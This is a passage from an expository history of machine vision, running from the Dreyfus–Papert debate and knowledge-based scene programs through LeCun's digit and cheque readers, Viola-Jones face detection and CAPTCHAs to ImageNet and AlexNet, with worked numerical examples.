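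Dreyfus's point about family resemblances is stronger. A weighted sum doesn't require any one trait, so it can handle relatives who share different features, but somebody or something must still choose good features and weights. Dreyfus assumed this meant writing them down as explicit rules.

### Papert's reply

Papert's 1968 memo, a draft he marked as not for distribution, is a long and angry answer to Dreyfus. Much of it concerns chess, including an MIT program that had by then beaten Dreyfus, but several of its arguments deal with seeing.

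Papert replied that the obstacle to machines reading print was money. He considered a print reader so straightforward in principle that it hardly counted as AI, and said the difficulty was reading a word more cheaply than a typist could. He also thought it absurd to compare print readers with the moon landing, as Dreyfus had, when the moon project's research budget was 10,000 times as large. Papert was partly right, since cost did decide which machines sold. But money alone doesn't explain why no machine on sale could read ordinary documents reliably, which led buyers to redesign typefaces and cheques.

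Papert had a better answer to Dreyfus's argument about context, which was that a computer would be stuck in a circle if the meaning of each word depended on the words around it, because it would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this to a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. We cannot find *x* from either equation without knowing *y*, or *y* without knowing *x*, but we can find both by using the equations together. Adding them gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Mutual dependence may make things hard to work out, but it does not make it impossible.

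Papert also had a working example in a program by Adolfo Guzman, whose name appears on the plan for the summer project. The program divided a drawing of piled-up blocks into separate objects. Where one block partly hides another, the lines often meet in a T. The program could not determine from a single T which of the surrounding regions belonged together, but it could combine the evidence from many such joins to interpret the whole pile. Dreyfus had said that a computer could not see a line drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other, but Papert thought that Guzman's program could easily do it.

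Papert had less progress to report on faces. Early face recognition programs measured features such as the distance between the eyes in a photograph, and they were not good enough to identify a wanted criminal. They often went wrong because they ignored depth, such as a protruding chin or sunken cheeks. W. W. Bledsoe, in Texas, was starting to build programs that used depth. Papert admitted that he could not show a machine that recognised family resemblances, but replied that Dreyfus had not said how well people do it. The few studies Papert knew of suggested that untrained people rely heavily on certain features, even though they feel they are responding to the whole face, and that training them to look at specific features improves their performance.

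This was part of a broader complaint that Dreyfus's critic called the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had argued that a program for betting on horses would sometimes overlook an important fact, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But every person also overlooks such facts, so an occasional failure doesn't show that a program falls short of ordinary human performance.

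Papert also imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. An observer could find rules that roughly described its choices but might never work out the exact rule, and might conclude that no program could sort the cubes that way, even though a program was sorting them. So the fact that we cannot say how we recognise a face or a game is poor evidence that no program can.

Dreyfus and Papert disagreed angrily, but both thought that seeing well required a great deal. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not have what seeing well required. Papert thought it required mostly knowledge, and that the main barriers were money and the number of talented people available to write that knowledge down.

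### Programs that used knowledge of the scene

In the 1970s and 1980s several laboratories tried to write down the knowledge that seeing was thought to require, for limited kinds of scene. They had found that programs that split photographs into regions by colour and brightness made many mistakes. A shadow across a road cut it into two regions, and a white van in front of a pale sky merged with the sky. A program could correct such errors if it had identified the scene as a street, but to do that it had to recognise the road and the van.

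Suppose a photograph contains a smooth grey strip with a white shape on it. Judging by appearance alone, a program scores the strip 0.55 for "river" and 0.45 for "road", and the white shape 0.6 for "van" and 0.4 for "boat". If it picks the highest-scoring label for each region, it reports a van on a river. If it is also given the rule that vans go on roads and boats go on rivers, it can multiply the scores for each pair the rule allows. Road and van score 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, while river and boat score 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the program labels the scene a street.

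Then it finds a thin upright region, which it scores 0.6 for "mast" and 0.4 for "lamp post". Lamp posts are found on streets and masts on boats.

| Scene | Strip | White shape | Upright | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | road, 0.45 | van, 0.6 | lamp post, 0.4 | 0.108 |
| River | river, 0.55 | boat, 0.4 | mast, 0.6 | 0.132 |

The river interpretation now fits best, and the third region has changed the labels of the first two. The problem is like Papert's pair of equations, but with guesses in place of exact numbers. The program avoids the circularity by choosing all the labels together.

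This takes much more work as pictures get more complex. Three regions with two possible labels each give eight combinations, but thirty regions with twenty possible labels each give about 10^39. A program cannot try them all, so it has to guess the scene early and then check the guess. It also needs to know which objects belong together. For 1,000 kinds of object, someone has to judge about half a million pairs and allow for exceptions, such as boats towed along roads on trailers.

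Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman built VISIONS at the University of Massachusetts to interpret colour photographs of outdoor scenes such as houses. The system described each image at several levels, from lines and patches up to objects and whole scenes, and used stored outlines of typical scenes, called schemas. Patches that looked like a roof and a wall suggested a house, and the house schema then led the program to look for windows, or for sky above the roof.

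ACRONYM, which Rodney Brooks developed at Stanford around 1980, relied on geometry instead. A user described objects as three-dimensional shapes with ranges of permitted sizes, and the program predicted what they would look like in an image. Its best-known test was finding aircraft in aerial photographs. An aircraft's length in a photograph depends on its real length and the camera's height, so a 70-metre airliner seen from 2,000 metres looks as long as a 35-metre one seen from 1,000 metres. If the program could establish either the real length or the camera's height, it could narrow down the other, along with the size of everything else on the ground.

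Both systems were narrow, since they worked on the kinds of scene their builders had given them knowledge about. Extending them to any photograph would apparently have meant giving them knowledge of everything that anyone might photograph, which is a large part of what we mean by general intelligence. This is probably the period's best argument that vision needs a general mind, but it assumes that the program must label the regions of the scene correctly and that people must supply its knowledge. A program that only had to return "street" or "river" for the whole photograph might manage with a rough statistical impression, without ever deciding what the upright thing was.

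### Marr's case against starting with knowledge

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked at MIT, thought the knowledge-based programs had started in the wrong place. In *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death, he described seeing as a series of stages. The first finds edges and other changes in brightness. The next works out how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces. The last builds a three-dimensional description of the object's shape, which can then be compared with stored shapes. In his account, the early stages rely on assumptions that hold for almost any scene, such as that surfaces are mostly smooth, and do not require knowledge of what the objects are.

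Some of his best evidence came from random-dot pictures, which the psychologist Bela Julesz had popularised. The left eye sees a field of random dots, and the right eye sees the same field with a square patch shifted slightly sideways. Neither picture contains anything recognisable, but a person who views them together sees a square floating in front of or behind the background. Recognition cannot produce the depth, because there is nothing to recognise until the depth appears.

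In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio published a procedure that did the same. Any dot in one picture could match many dots in the other, so their procedure kept the matches that fitted two assumptions, that each dot belongs to only one place on one surface and that depth usually changes gradually. Both assumptions apply equally to offices and forests.

Marr was also impressed by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's account of patients who had lost knowledge about objects, and could not name them or say what they were for, but could still perceive their shapes.

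This is good evidence that much of seeing does not need general knowledge, and it shows that the field disagreed on the point. It doesn't settle how people or machines name things. Knowing that the grey strip is flat and horizontal would not tell a program whether it was a road or a river, and Marr accepted that more specific knowledge might come in later. His own approach was also demanding, because it required a full description of an object's three-dimensional shape before the object could be named. Like Hanson and Riseman, he treated naming as the end of a long analysis. Neither his argument nor theirs would have much bearing on a program that could go from pixels to a label without that analysis.

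### What Hofstadter wrote about the letter A

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is perhaps the person most often cited for the idea that recognising letters takes real intelligence. His argument began as a reply to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose program for designing typefaces, Metafont, described letters by adjustable numbers such as stroke width. Knuth had printed Psalm 23 in type that changed gradually from letter to letter as 28 of these numbers varied. He had jokingly asked whether anybody needed a typeface a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica.

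Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, thought that no single set of adjustable numbers could cover every typeface. He printed 56 capital A's in very different styles. Many are closed at the bottom, open at the top, or both. Some have no crossbar and others have two or three. He concluded that no recipe could produce all possible A's and nothing else, however many adjustments it allowed.

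Hofstadter divided the task of producing every A and nothing else into two parts. Producing every A is easy, because a program can print every possible pattern of black and white squares. A five-by-five grid has 33,554,432 patterns, including every A that can be drawn on it. The second part is to discard everything that is not an A, including K's and, on larger grids, pictures of frogs and grandmothers. A program that did this would be an image classifier with two labels. Hofstadter called such a program "hard—very hard" to write, but he did not call it impossible or say anywhere in the article that it would take general intelligence.

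His strongest claim was that no finite thing, whether an "inanimate mechanism or animate organism", could ever produce all A's and only A's. He compared this with Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system of a certain power can prove every truth about arithmetic, but he called the comparison a metaphor that nobody could prove. Better and better machines could come closer to the full set of A's, but like people, they would never reach it.

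He even outlined how a program might recognise letters. It would look for roles, such as "crossbar", that a stroke might fill well or badly, rather than measure fixed parts. It would apply several tests to each stroke, add up a score and compare it with a threshold, so a stroke could be a crossbar without passing every test. He wrote that a program to design typefaces along these lines was "not an impossibility".

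Later readers have described the article as more pessimistic about machines than it is. Zender (2026) introduces a reprint of it, in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, by saying that machines are limited by being machines, which leaves out the animate organism. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022), a blog post about Hofstadter's essays of the period, credits him with seeing that recognising letters was critical to AI, and adds that it was one of the first tasks modern neural networks did well. But recognising letters that people ordinarily write is much easier than telling every A a designer might invent from everything that is not an A.

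Hofstadter eventually made the claim that people attribute to him. In a 1995 essay, *On Seeing A's and Seeing As*, he argued that a program would need full-scale intelligence to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do. A machine can read account numbers without that flexibility.

### A name for the belief

The term "AI-complete" came into use only after most of these arguments had been made. Fanya Montalvo, an AI researcher, coined it in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, about a program that daydreamed. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, and explained that solving any one problem in AI would let us solve all the others. The Jargon File added an entry for the term in March 1991, and in 1992 Stuart Shapiro's article on artificial intelligence in the field's standard encyclopedia included a section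 on AI-complete tasks.

Mueller claims that a solution to one problem would give us solutions to the rest, which is a stronger claim than that a task needs general intelligence. A machine that could answer any question about any picture could also translate a sentence or solve an equation, because we could photograph the page and ask for the translation or the solution. So scene understanding, with no limit on the pictures or the questions, includes much of the rest of AI.

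We can't use an ordinary image classifier to translate text, however accurately it sorts photographs into dogs, bicycles and cars. Image classification is a smaller task because both its labels and its inputs are limited. The inputs are pictures that a program can label without reading and reasoning about them. If they were photographs of arbitrary written statements, a classifier with only the labels "true" and "false" could answer a great many questions.

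### Human flexibility and useful recognition

Most of the claims in this period were about seeing as flexibly as a person. Hofstadter wrote about every letter A that anyone might draw, and the argument behind VISIONS was strongest for a program that had to interpret any scene. Neither rules out a narrow system that recognises varied images well enough to be worth paying for.

The standard for a useful machine is much lower than recognizing every possible A, as Stevens's costings had shown for print. A machine for handwritten forms could reject every unfamiliar letter and leave it to a clerk, and its owner would not care that Hofstadter could draw an A it couldn't recognize.

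Dreyfus is the exception. He conceded that nobody could say in advance how closely clever programming might approximate human performance, and he knew of programs that learned to recognise hand-printed letters of different sizes and orientations. Yet beside "recognition of varied and distorted patterns" he wrote "None", without saying how much variation he meant or how accurate a program would have to be. If he meant that no program could match people on every pattern, a useful handwriting reader would not refute him. But he was writing about reading machines that people had tried to build and sell, and he told his readers that digital computers were probably near the limit of what they could do. If he meant practical machines like these, his claim covers handwriting on cheques and faces in photographs, and one digital program that handled either usefully would refute it.

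## Learned classifiers on cheques, faces and web forms, 1989 to 2009

The address readers of the 1960s left handwriting to clerks. Engineers had taught machines to read print by writing down what distinguished one character from another, but people write a 4 or a 7 in too many ways for such rules to work. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories published another approach in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. They gave a computer thousands of digits from real envelopes, each labelled with the right answer, and had it work out which features to use. A single network handled every step from the tidied-up image of a digit to its label. In *Deep Neural Nets*, published 33 years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the earliest real-world use he knew of for a neural network trained this way from end to end.

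### How a convolutional network learns its own features

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small grids of learned weights, called filters, at every position in an image.

The filter below responds to upright strokes. "#" marks ink, which counts as 1, and blank squares count as 0.

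```
filter        image A       map A          image B       map B
-1  2 -1      . # . . .      6  -3   0     . . # . .     -3   6  -3
-1  2 -1      . # . . .      6  -3   0     . . # . .     -3   6  -3
-1  2 -1      . # . . .      6  -3   0     . . # . .     -3   6  -3
              . # . . .                    . . # . .
              . # . . .                    . . # . .
```

With the filter over the top left corner of image A, the total is the sum of each square multiplied by the weight on top of it. The three inked squares lie under weights of 2, so the total is 6. One column further right, the ink lies under the left-hand weights and the total is -3. The nine positions give a grid of nine numbers, called a feature map. In image B the stroke is one column further right, and so are the 6s. Template matching lacks this property, which is why a clean R shifted by one column matched the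 stored P better than the stored R.

The network then discards some detail about position, because the exact place of a feature varies from one writer to the next. After each layer of filters, LeCun's design averages every block of four neighbouring values into one, which halves the width and height of the map. Researchers now call this kind of step pooling. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a 7, which we can identify from the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down, without knowing exactly where each of them is. Another layer of filters detects combinations of features in the smaller maps, and the last layer has ten units, one for each digit.

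The weights start out random, and training corrects them. For an image of a 7, the unit for 7 should output +1 and the other nine should output -1. The program compares the network's outputs with these targets and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.

A unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.4 has an output of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.6, or 0.36 when squared. A change to the first weight affects the output twice as much as an equal change to the second, so the program changes the first weight twice as much. Adding 0.12 and 0.06 gives weights of 0.32 and 0.46, an output of 0.55 and a squared error of about 0.20. Training consists of thousands of such corrections over thousands of images.

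Most weights are several layers away from the output, so back-propagation starts there and works backwards, one layer at a time, to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. When a filter uses the same weight at hundreds of positions, the program adds up the effects at all of them and corrects the weight once. A filter can become a detector of upright strokes without anyone programming it to, if such weights reduce the error on the training digits. In 1960, Selfridge and Neisser could not see how a program could generate its own features.

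Sharing the weights makes training much easier. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues, described the next version of the system in 1990. The network's first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, or 2,304 units in all. Each unit had 26 weights, one for each input in a five-by-five patch plus a constant. All the units in a map shared the same weights, so the layer needed only 104. With separate weights for each unit, it would have needed 59,904, or about 1.8 million if each unit had also taken in the whole 28-by-28 input. The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights to learn.

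A network with fewer free numbers is less able to memorise its examples, so its accuracy on them is a better guide to its accuracy on new ones. LeCun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the gap between the two error rates:

E(test) − E(training) = k × (h / P)^α

Here *P* is the number of training examples, *h* measures the network's capacity to fit complicated patterns, *k* is a constant and *α* is between 0.5 and 1. Halving *h* shrinks the gap by 29% to 50%. Doubling the number of examples would do the same, but examples were expensive. A network with too little capacity, however, can't fit even the digits it trained on. The engineers still supplied some knowledge by assuming that useful features are small and can turn up anywhere in the image. But this assumption holds for almost any picture, much like Marr's assumption that surfaces are mostly smooth.

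### Digits from the Buffalo post office

The digits came from handwritten ZIP codes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. Many people had written them, with all sorts of pens and varying care. Contractors for the Postal Service had already found the code on each envelope and cut it into separate digits, and Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged that parts of this work were very hard in themselves. The researchers trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones, each scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. They tested it on 2,007 other handwritten digits and 700 printed ones in typefaces that were not in the training set. Training and testing took about three days on a workstation.

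The network misclassified 3.4% of the test digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, where the error rate was about 4.6%. About half the errors involved digits that the earlier step had cut up badly, and another quarter involved mislabelled images. A few others involved digits that were ambiguous even to people, and the researchers could not explain a few more.

Le Cun and colleagues pointed out that a user cares less about the raw error rate than about how many images the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their program rejected a digit if the highest of the ten outputs was too low, if the second highest was too high, or if the two were too close together. Rejecting 9% of the handwritten digits brought the error rate on the rest down to 1%. They set these limits using the test digits, so the result would probably be slightly worse on new ones.

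A ZIP code has at least five digits, so reading a whole code is harder than reading the single digits in the benchmark. If rejections and errors fell on digits at random, the machine would accept all five digits of only 62% of codes, and about 5% of the accepted codes would contain a mistake. The true figures would probably be better, because one person's bad handwriting tends to spoil several digits of the same code. A sorting machine could also check the code against the town's name.

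### The cheque reader

LeCun's group next worked on bank cheques. A cheque gives the amount in both figures and words, and their system read only the figures. On a personal cheque the figures are easy to find because they are in a standard place, but hard to read because they are handwritten. On a business cheque they are usually clearly printed but can be almost anywhere, among dates, cheque numbers and warnings such as "not to exceed" followed by another amount.

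The program first marked several areas that might contain the amount and cut the ink in each into pieces. A piece might be a whole digit or half of a broken 5, so the program kept many possible ways of grouping the pieces. A convolutional network called LeNet-5, with 345,308 connections and 60,000 adjustable parameters, scored each group as one of 95 characters or as not a character. The program then discarded strings that could not be an amount of money and chose the remaining string with the best total score. It therefore decided where the characters began and ended at the same time as it identified them, much as the program in the street example chose "road" and "van" together.

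The researchers first trained the network on 500,000 images of handwritten and printed characters, along with slightly distorted copies. They then added characters cut from real cheques. The program estimated how probable its chosen amount was compared with all the alternatives, and rejected the cheque if the probability was too low.

"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) reports results for 646 business cheques that the software had classed as machine-printed. The system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. The previous system had read 68% of the same cheques correctly, rejected 31% and misread 1%. The paper attributes the improvement to a larger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and a design that was easier to adjust. One per cent of 646 is only six or seven cheques, so the real error rate could easily have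 been half or double that. These figures cover only cheques classed as machine-printed, though they are often taken as results on handwriting. The evidence for handwriting is less precise: the paper reports that the system was among the first to meet the banks' requirement on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques.

In 1995 outside firms tested the system against other commercial readers and found it better. NCR, which makes equipment for banks, built it into its cheque-reading machines, and several American banks had been using it since June 1996. By 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day. (One passage in the paper says millions a month.)

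### What rejection is worth to a bank

The banks required a machine to read half the cheques correctly and misread no more than 1%, with clerks handling the rest. Even a machine that left 49 cheques out of 100 to clerks could save money by reducing the number they had to read.

Suppose a clerk costs 5 cents per cheque and never makes a mistake, and correcting a misread cheque costs $2. These prices are invented, and the table leaves out the price of the machine.

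| Per 1,000 cheques | Rejected | Misread | Clerks | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks only | n/a | 0 | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| The banks' minimum | 490 | 10 | $24.50 | $20 | $44.50 |
| Earlier system | 310 | 10 | $15.50 | $20 | $35.50 |
| LeNet-5 system | 170 | 10 | $8.50 | $20 | $28.50 |

A system that only meets the minimum saves $5.50 per 1,000 cheques, so the machine would have to process a great many cheques to pay for itself. The LeNet-5 system saves $21.50 per 1,000. It reads only 14 percentage points more of the cheques correctly than its predecessor, but it cuts the clerks' work by 45%.

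Whether these machines save money depends on the cost of an error. A machine that just meets the minimum processes 510 cheques that clerks would otherwise handle, which saves $25.50, and makes ten errors. It breaks even when an error costs $2.55, or 51 times the cost of a clerk processing one cheque. The LeNet-5 system breaks even at $4.15, or 83 times that cost.

If the bank had no clerks to fall back on, LeNet-5 would have to guess at the 170 cheques it would have rejected. If it got half of them right, it would make 95 errors in all. Those errors would cost $190, almost four times as much as having clerks read every cheque. At these prices, the rule for rejection given earlier means that the machine should answer only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be right. Banks could use a machine that fell far short of human ability because they already employed people who could read the difficult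 cheques.

Correcting misread cheques accounts for $20 of the LeNet-5 system's $28.50 cost. Halving the misreadings would save $10, while perfectly reading every cheque the system rejects would save $8.50. The banks therefore had reason to care more about the 1% of cheques it misread than about the 17% it rejected.

### Finding faces in a photograph

A camera that looks for faces has no clerk to help it and must make many more decisions than a cheque reader. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) treated face detection as image classification repeated many times. The program placed a square window on the photograph, labelled its contents "face" or "not a face", then moved the window slightly and repeated the process until it had covered the whole picture at many window sizes. The 130 test photographs contained 507 faces and about 75 million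 windows, so a classifier that labelled 99.9% of the windows correctly would have raised about 75,000 false alarms. The same difficulty had defeated automatic screening of cervical smears.

The program uses crude features, each of which is the total brightness inside some rectangles minus the total inside neighbouring ones. The most useful feature compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and the next most useful compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 160,000 possible features.

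Adding up thousands of pixel values for each feature would be slow, so the program first makes a table of running totals. Each entry is the sum of all the pixel values above it and to its left, including its own.

```
brightness        running totals
2  1  3  4         2   3   6  10
1  5  2  0         3   9  14  18
3  2  6  1         6  14  25  30
4  0  1  2        10  18  30  37
```

The four squares in the middle are 5, 2, 2 and 6, which add up to 15. The program can get this sum from the table by taking the entry at their bottom right corner (25) and subtracting the total for the row above them (6) and the total for the column to their left (6). It then adds back the corner that was subtracted twice (2), which gives 25 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 15. A rectangle of 10,000 squares takes the same four look-ups, so the program can check large faces as quickly as small ones.

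An existing learning method called AdaBoost chose which features to use. It tries every feature on the training examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. It then reduces the weight of the examples that feature got right, so the ones it got wrong count for more in the next choice. If the first feature is wrong on 20% of the examples, those examples have half the total weight in the next round. The finished classifier takes a vote among the chosen features, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The early features were wrong 10% to 30% of the time and the later ones 40% to 50%, which is hardly better than guessing. Together, 200 features found 95% of faces and raised one false alarm per 14,084 windows.

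This was still too many false alarms, and the classifier took 0.7 seconds for a small picture. Viola and Jones solved both problems by splitting the classifier into a series of stages, which they called a cascade. A window is dropped as soon as it fails a stage, and counts as a face only if it passes them all. The first stage uses one or two features and removes about half the windows while keeping almost every face. They trained each later stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted.

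*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) works through an example of a cascade with ten stages. If each stage keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps 0.99^10, or about 90%. If each stage also keeps 30% of the non-faces that reach it, the cascade keeps 0.3^10, or about 0.0006%. Each stage can therefore let through many non-faces, so long as it almost never rejects a face. The rates multiply exactly because each is measured only on the windows that reach that stage. But the surviving non-faces look most like faces, so later stages need many more features to remove 70% of them.

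The cascade is also fast. The average non-face in this example goes through about 1.4 stages before the program drops it. The real detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, and used an average of ten features per window. It processed 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary computer of the time, about 15 times as fast as the quickest detector available for comparison. On the test photographs it found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false alarms, or one for every 1.5 million windows, and 93.9% with 167 false alarms.

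The detector found only upright faces seen from the front, and it couldn't identify whose they were, which was the task of the early programs that Papert described. Even so, finding faces in photographs looks like the sort of task for which VISIONS used knowledge of the scene. The cascade has no description of an eye and uses nothing outside the window it is examining. Its design takes advantage of the fact that most places in most photographs are easy to rule out as faces.

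### CAPTCHAs as bets on what machines cannot do

Predictions about AI are usually vague, but website owners made more precise ones when they began using tests that they hoped people could pass and programs could not. They wanted these tests because programs could pose as human users. In 1999, for example, Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

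Such a test is called a CAPTCHA. In the best-known kind, the user reads a distorted word. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA* in 2003. They conceded that nobody can prove that a program cannot pass a test that people can pass, because the human brain, which they regarded as a program, passes it. They therefore borrowed a practice from cryptography, where designers state which problem they assume nobody can solve. Their definition requires that any program that passes the test could also be used to solve a hard problem in AI. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that finding one would be difficult.

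This is a much weaker claim than saying the task is AI-complete, because it refers only to what experts think of current methods. Von Ahn and colleagues expected it to stop being true, since most AI problems that people had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess, had eventually been solved. They considered this an advantage. If nobody broke the test, websites could tell people from programs, and if somebody did, a useful problem in computer vision would have been solved, even if the work was done by criminals who wanted free email accounts.

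They also showed that repeating a test makes it harder for programs to pass. If the best program passes one time in ten, it passes twice in a row only one time in a hundred. This works as long as people are clearly better than programs, because people seldom fail even when the test is repeated several times.

Asirra, a CAPTCHA that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2007, showed users 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. The pictures came from Petfinder, a site for rehoming pets, which had three million that animal shelter staff had already sorted. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) found that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance without a major advance in machine vision. Blind guessing on a single test succeeds once in 4,096 tries, so their estimate must allow for more than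 one test, probably through the safeguards they proposed against repeated attempts.

Accuracy on single photographs is more informative. Hugging Face's *The Asirra data set*, quoting the organisers of a later contest, reports that computer vision experts in an informal poll had said it would be difficult to exceed 60% without a major advance in the state of the art. If errors on different photographs are independent, accuracy on the whole 12-photograph test is the single-photograph accuracy raised to the 12th power.

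| Accuracy per photograph | Chance of getting all 12 right |
|---|---|
| 50%, blind guessing | 1 in 4,096 |
| 60%, the experts' threshold | 1 in 459 |
| 82.7%, best program in 2008 | about 1 in 10 |
| 98.9%, contest winner in 2014 | about 7 in 8 |
| 99.97%, people | about 249 in 250 |

The 2008 figure comes from Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, which gives a 10.3% chance of passing the whole test. The designers had estimated 0.2% for attacks by machine vision, about what 60% accuracy would give. Within a year, the major advance had either arrived or proved unnecessary. The experts had badly misjudged a well-defined task in their own field.

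BigDATAwire (2013) reported that Golle's accuracy was enough to make the Asirra test obsolete, but Golle concluded only that websites should not use it without safeguards. When the data-science company Kaggle turned the task into a contest, the winner labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, 2014).

People were still better. Passing 99.6% of tests implies about one error in 3,000 photographs, while the 2014 winner made one in 91. An animal shelter sorting its pictures might have noticed the difference, but a spammer would not. The bank's machine had to be cautious because a wrong answer was much more expensive than no answer. For a spammer, both cost almost nothing, so someone whose program passed one test in ten could run it ten times as often. An 82.7% classifier was therefore already useful in 2008. The benchmark also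 closely matched the actual use, since the contest photographs came from the same collection that Asirra used.

### Dreyfus's verdict on distorted patterns

In his 1965 table, Dreyfus wrote "None" for the kind of program that could recognise varied and distorted patterns. The Buffalo digits were varied and distorted by any ordinary standard, and a program running on a personal computer with an added signal-processing chip classified more than ten of them a second. Banks were paying for a related program by 1996. If his verdict was a forecast about practical machines, it was wrong.

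The conditions made these tasks easier. The digit reader had ten possible answers and received digits that someone else had cut out, and the cheque reader could reject difficult cheques. None of these programs matched people on every pattern. But Dreyfus was writing about commercial reading machines, and companies had been selling machines that rejected difficult cases since the 1950s.

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that these successes support him. He said that recognising such patterns would take a different kind of machine, one that worked with patterns and vague similarities instead of explicit rules. In a trained network, nobody has written down what makes a 7 a 7. The network recognises a new 7 by its resemblance to earlier ones, which may be hard to put into words. LeCun and colleagues wrote that the variety of natural data makes it "almost impossible to build an accurate recognition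 system entirely by hand". Dreyfus was right about the limits of handwritten rules at a time when many AI researchers were writing them.

The reply defends Dreyfus's other claims less well. LeCun's networks ran on ordinary digital computers, which Dreyfus had said were probably near their limit. They were also far from the brain simulation he had allowed for in principle, since the 1990 network learned only 2,578 numbers. The Viola-Jones detector is an even harder case for his defenders, because it is not a neural network. Like Selfridge's Pandemonium, it adds up weighted evidence from simple features. Dreyfus had mistakenly thought this method would need exponentially more work as the number of features grew.

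If we accept the reply anyway and count a learned network as the new kind of machine that Dreyfus wanted, his "None" remains true, but his larger argument has a problem. He had tied recognising distorted patterns to understanding language and solving open-ended problems, so a machine that managed the first should have been capable of much else. LeNet-5 could read a badly written 7, but it could not recognise a cat in a photograph, and neither could the bank's computer that ran it until someone collected thousands of labelled cat photographs and trained another network.

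## Naming objects in photographs: ImageNet and after, 2009 to 2026

Around 2007, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began collecting labelled photographs of nearly everything that has an English name. The most popular dataset for object recognition at the time covered 20 kinds of object. Most researchers were trying to improve their algorithms, and Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that working on data instead was "fairly contrarian".

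### How the collection and the contest worked

The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "German shepherd" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". They queried several search engines for each category, but the engines return at most about a thousand pictures per query. To get more, they added words from the category above, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

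Many of the search results showed something else, so people had to check them. Princeton undergraduates were too slow, so the team used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, to hire about 50,000 workers in 167 countries. Each worker saw a batch of pictures with a definition and marked the ones that fitted. Several workers checked each picture, and harder categories needed more of them. For example, five workers might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. The finished collection, ImageNet, had about 15 million photographs in 21,841 categories.

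The yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 of the categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers scored the programs on at least 100,000 others. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the five.

Allowing five guesses made up for the rule of one official label per photograph. But it also made some distinctions trivial, as Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. The list of labels includes five kinds of turtle, so a program that could not tell them apart could name all five and be marked correct.

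| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox and partner | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | Deeper convolutional network |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | Much deeper convolutional networks |

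The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last one comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which compares programs with people.

### What AlexNet changed

In 2010 and 2011, engineers still decided what the winning ImageNet programs measured. The programs recorded which way the edges ran in each small patch of a photograph, then condensed these records into one long list of numbers. Only the last step, which weighed the numbers to choose a label, was learned from examples.

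In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network that learned its features from raw colour values. The network, which other researchers later named AlexNet, had eight layers of weights and 60 million adjustable numbers, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. The team reported that removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two points, although those layers held very few of the weights.

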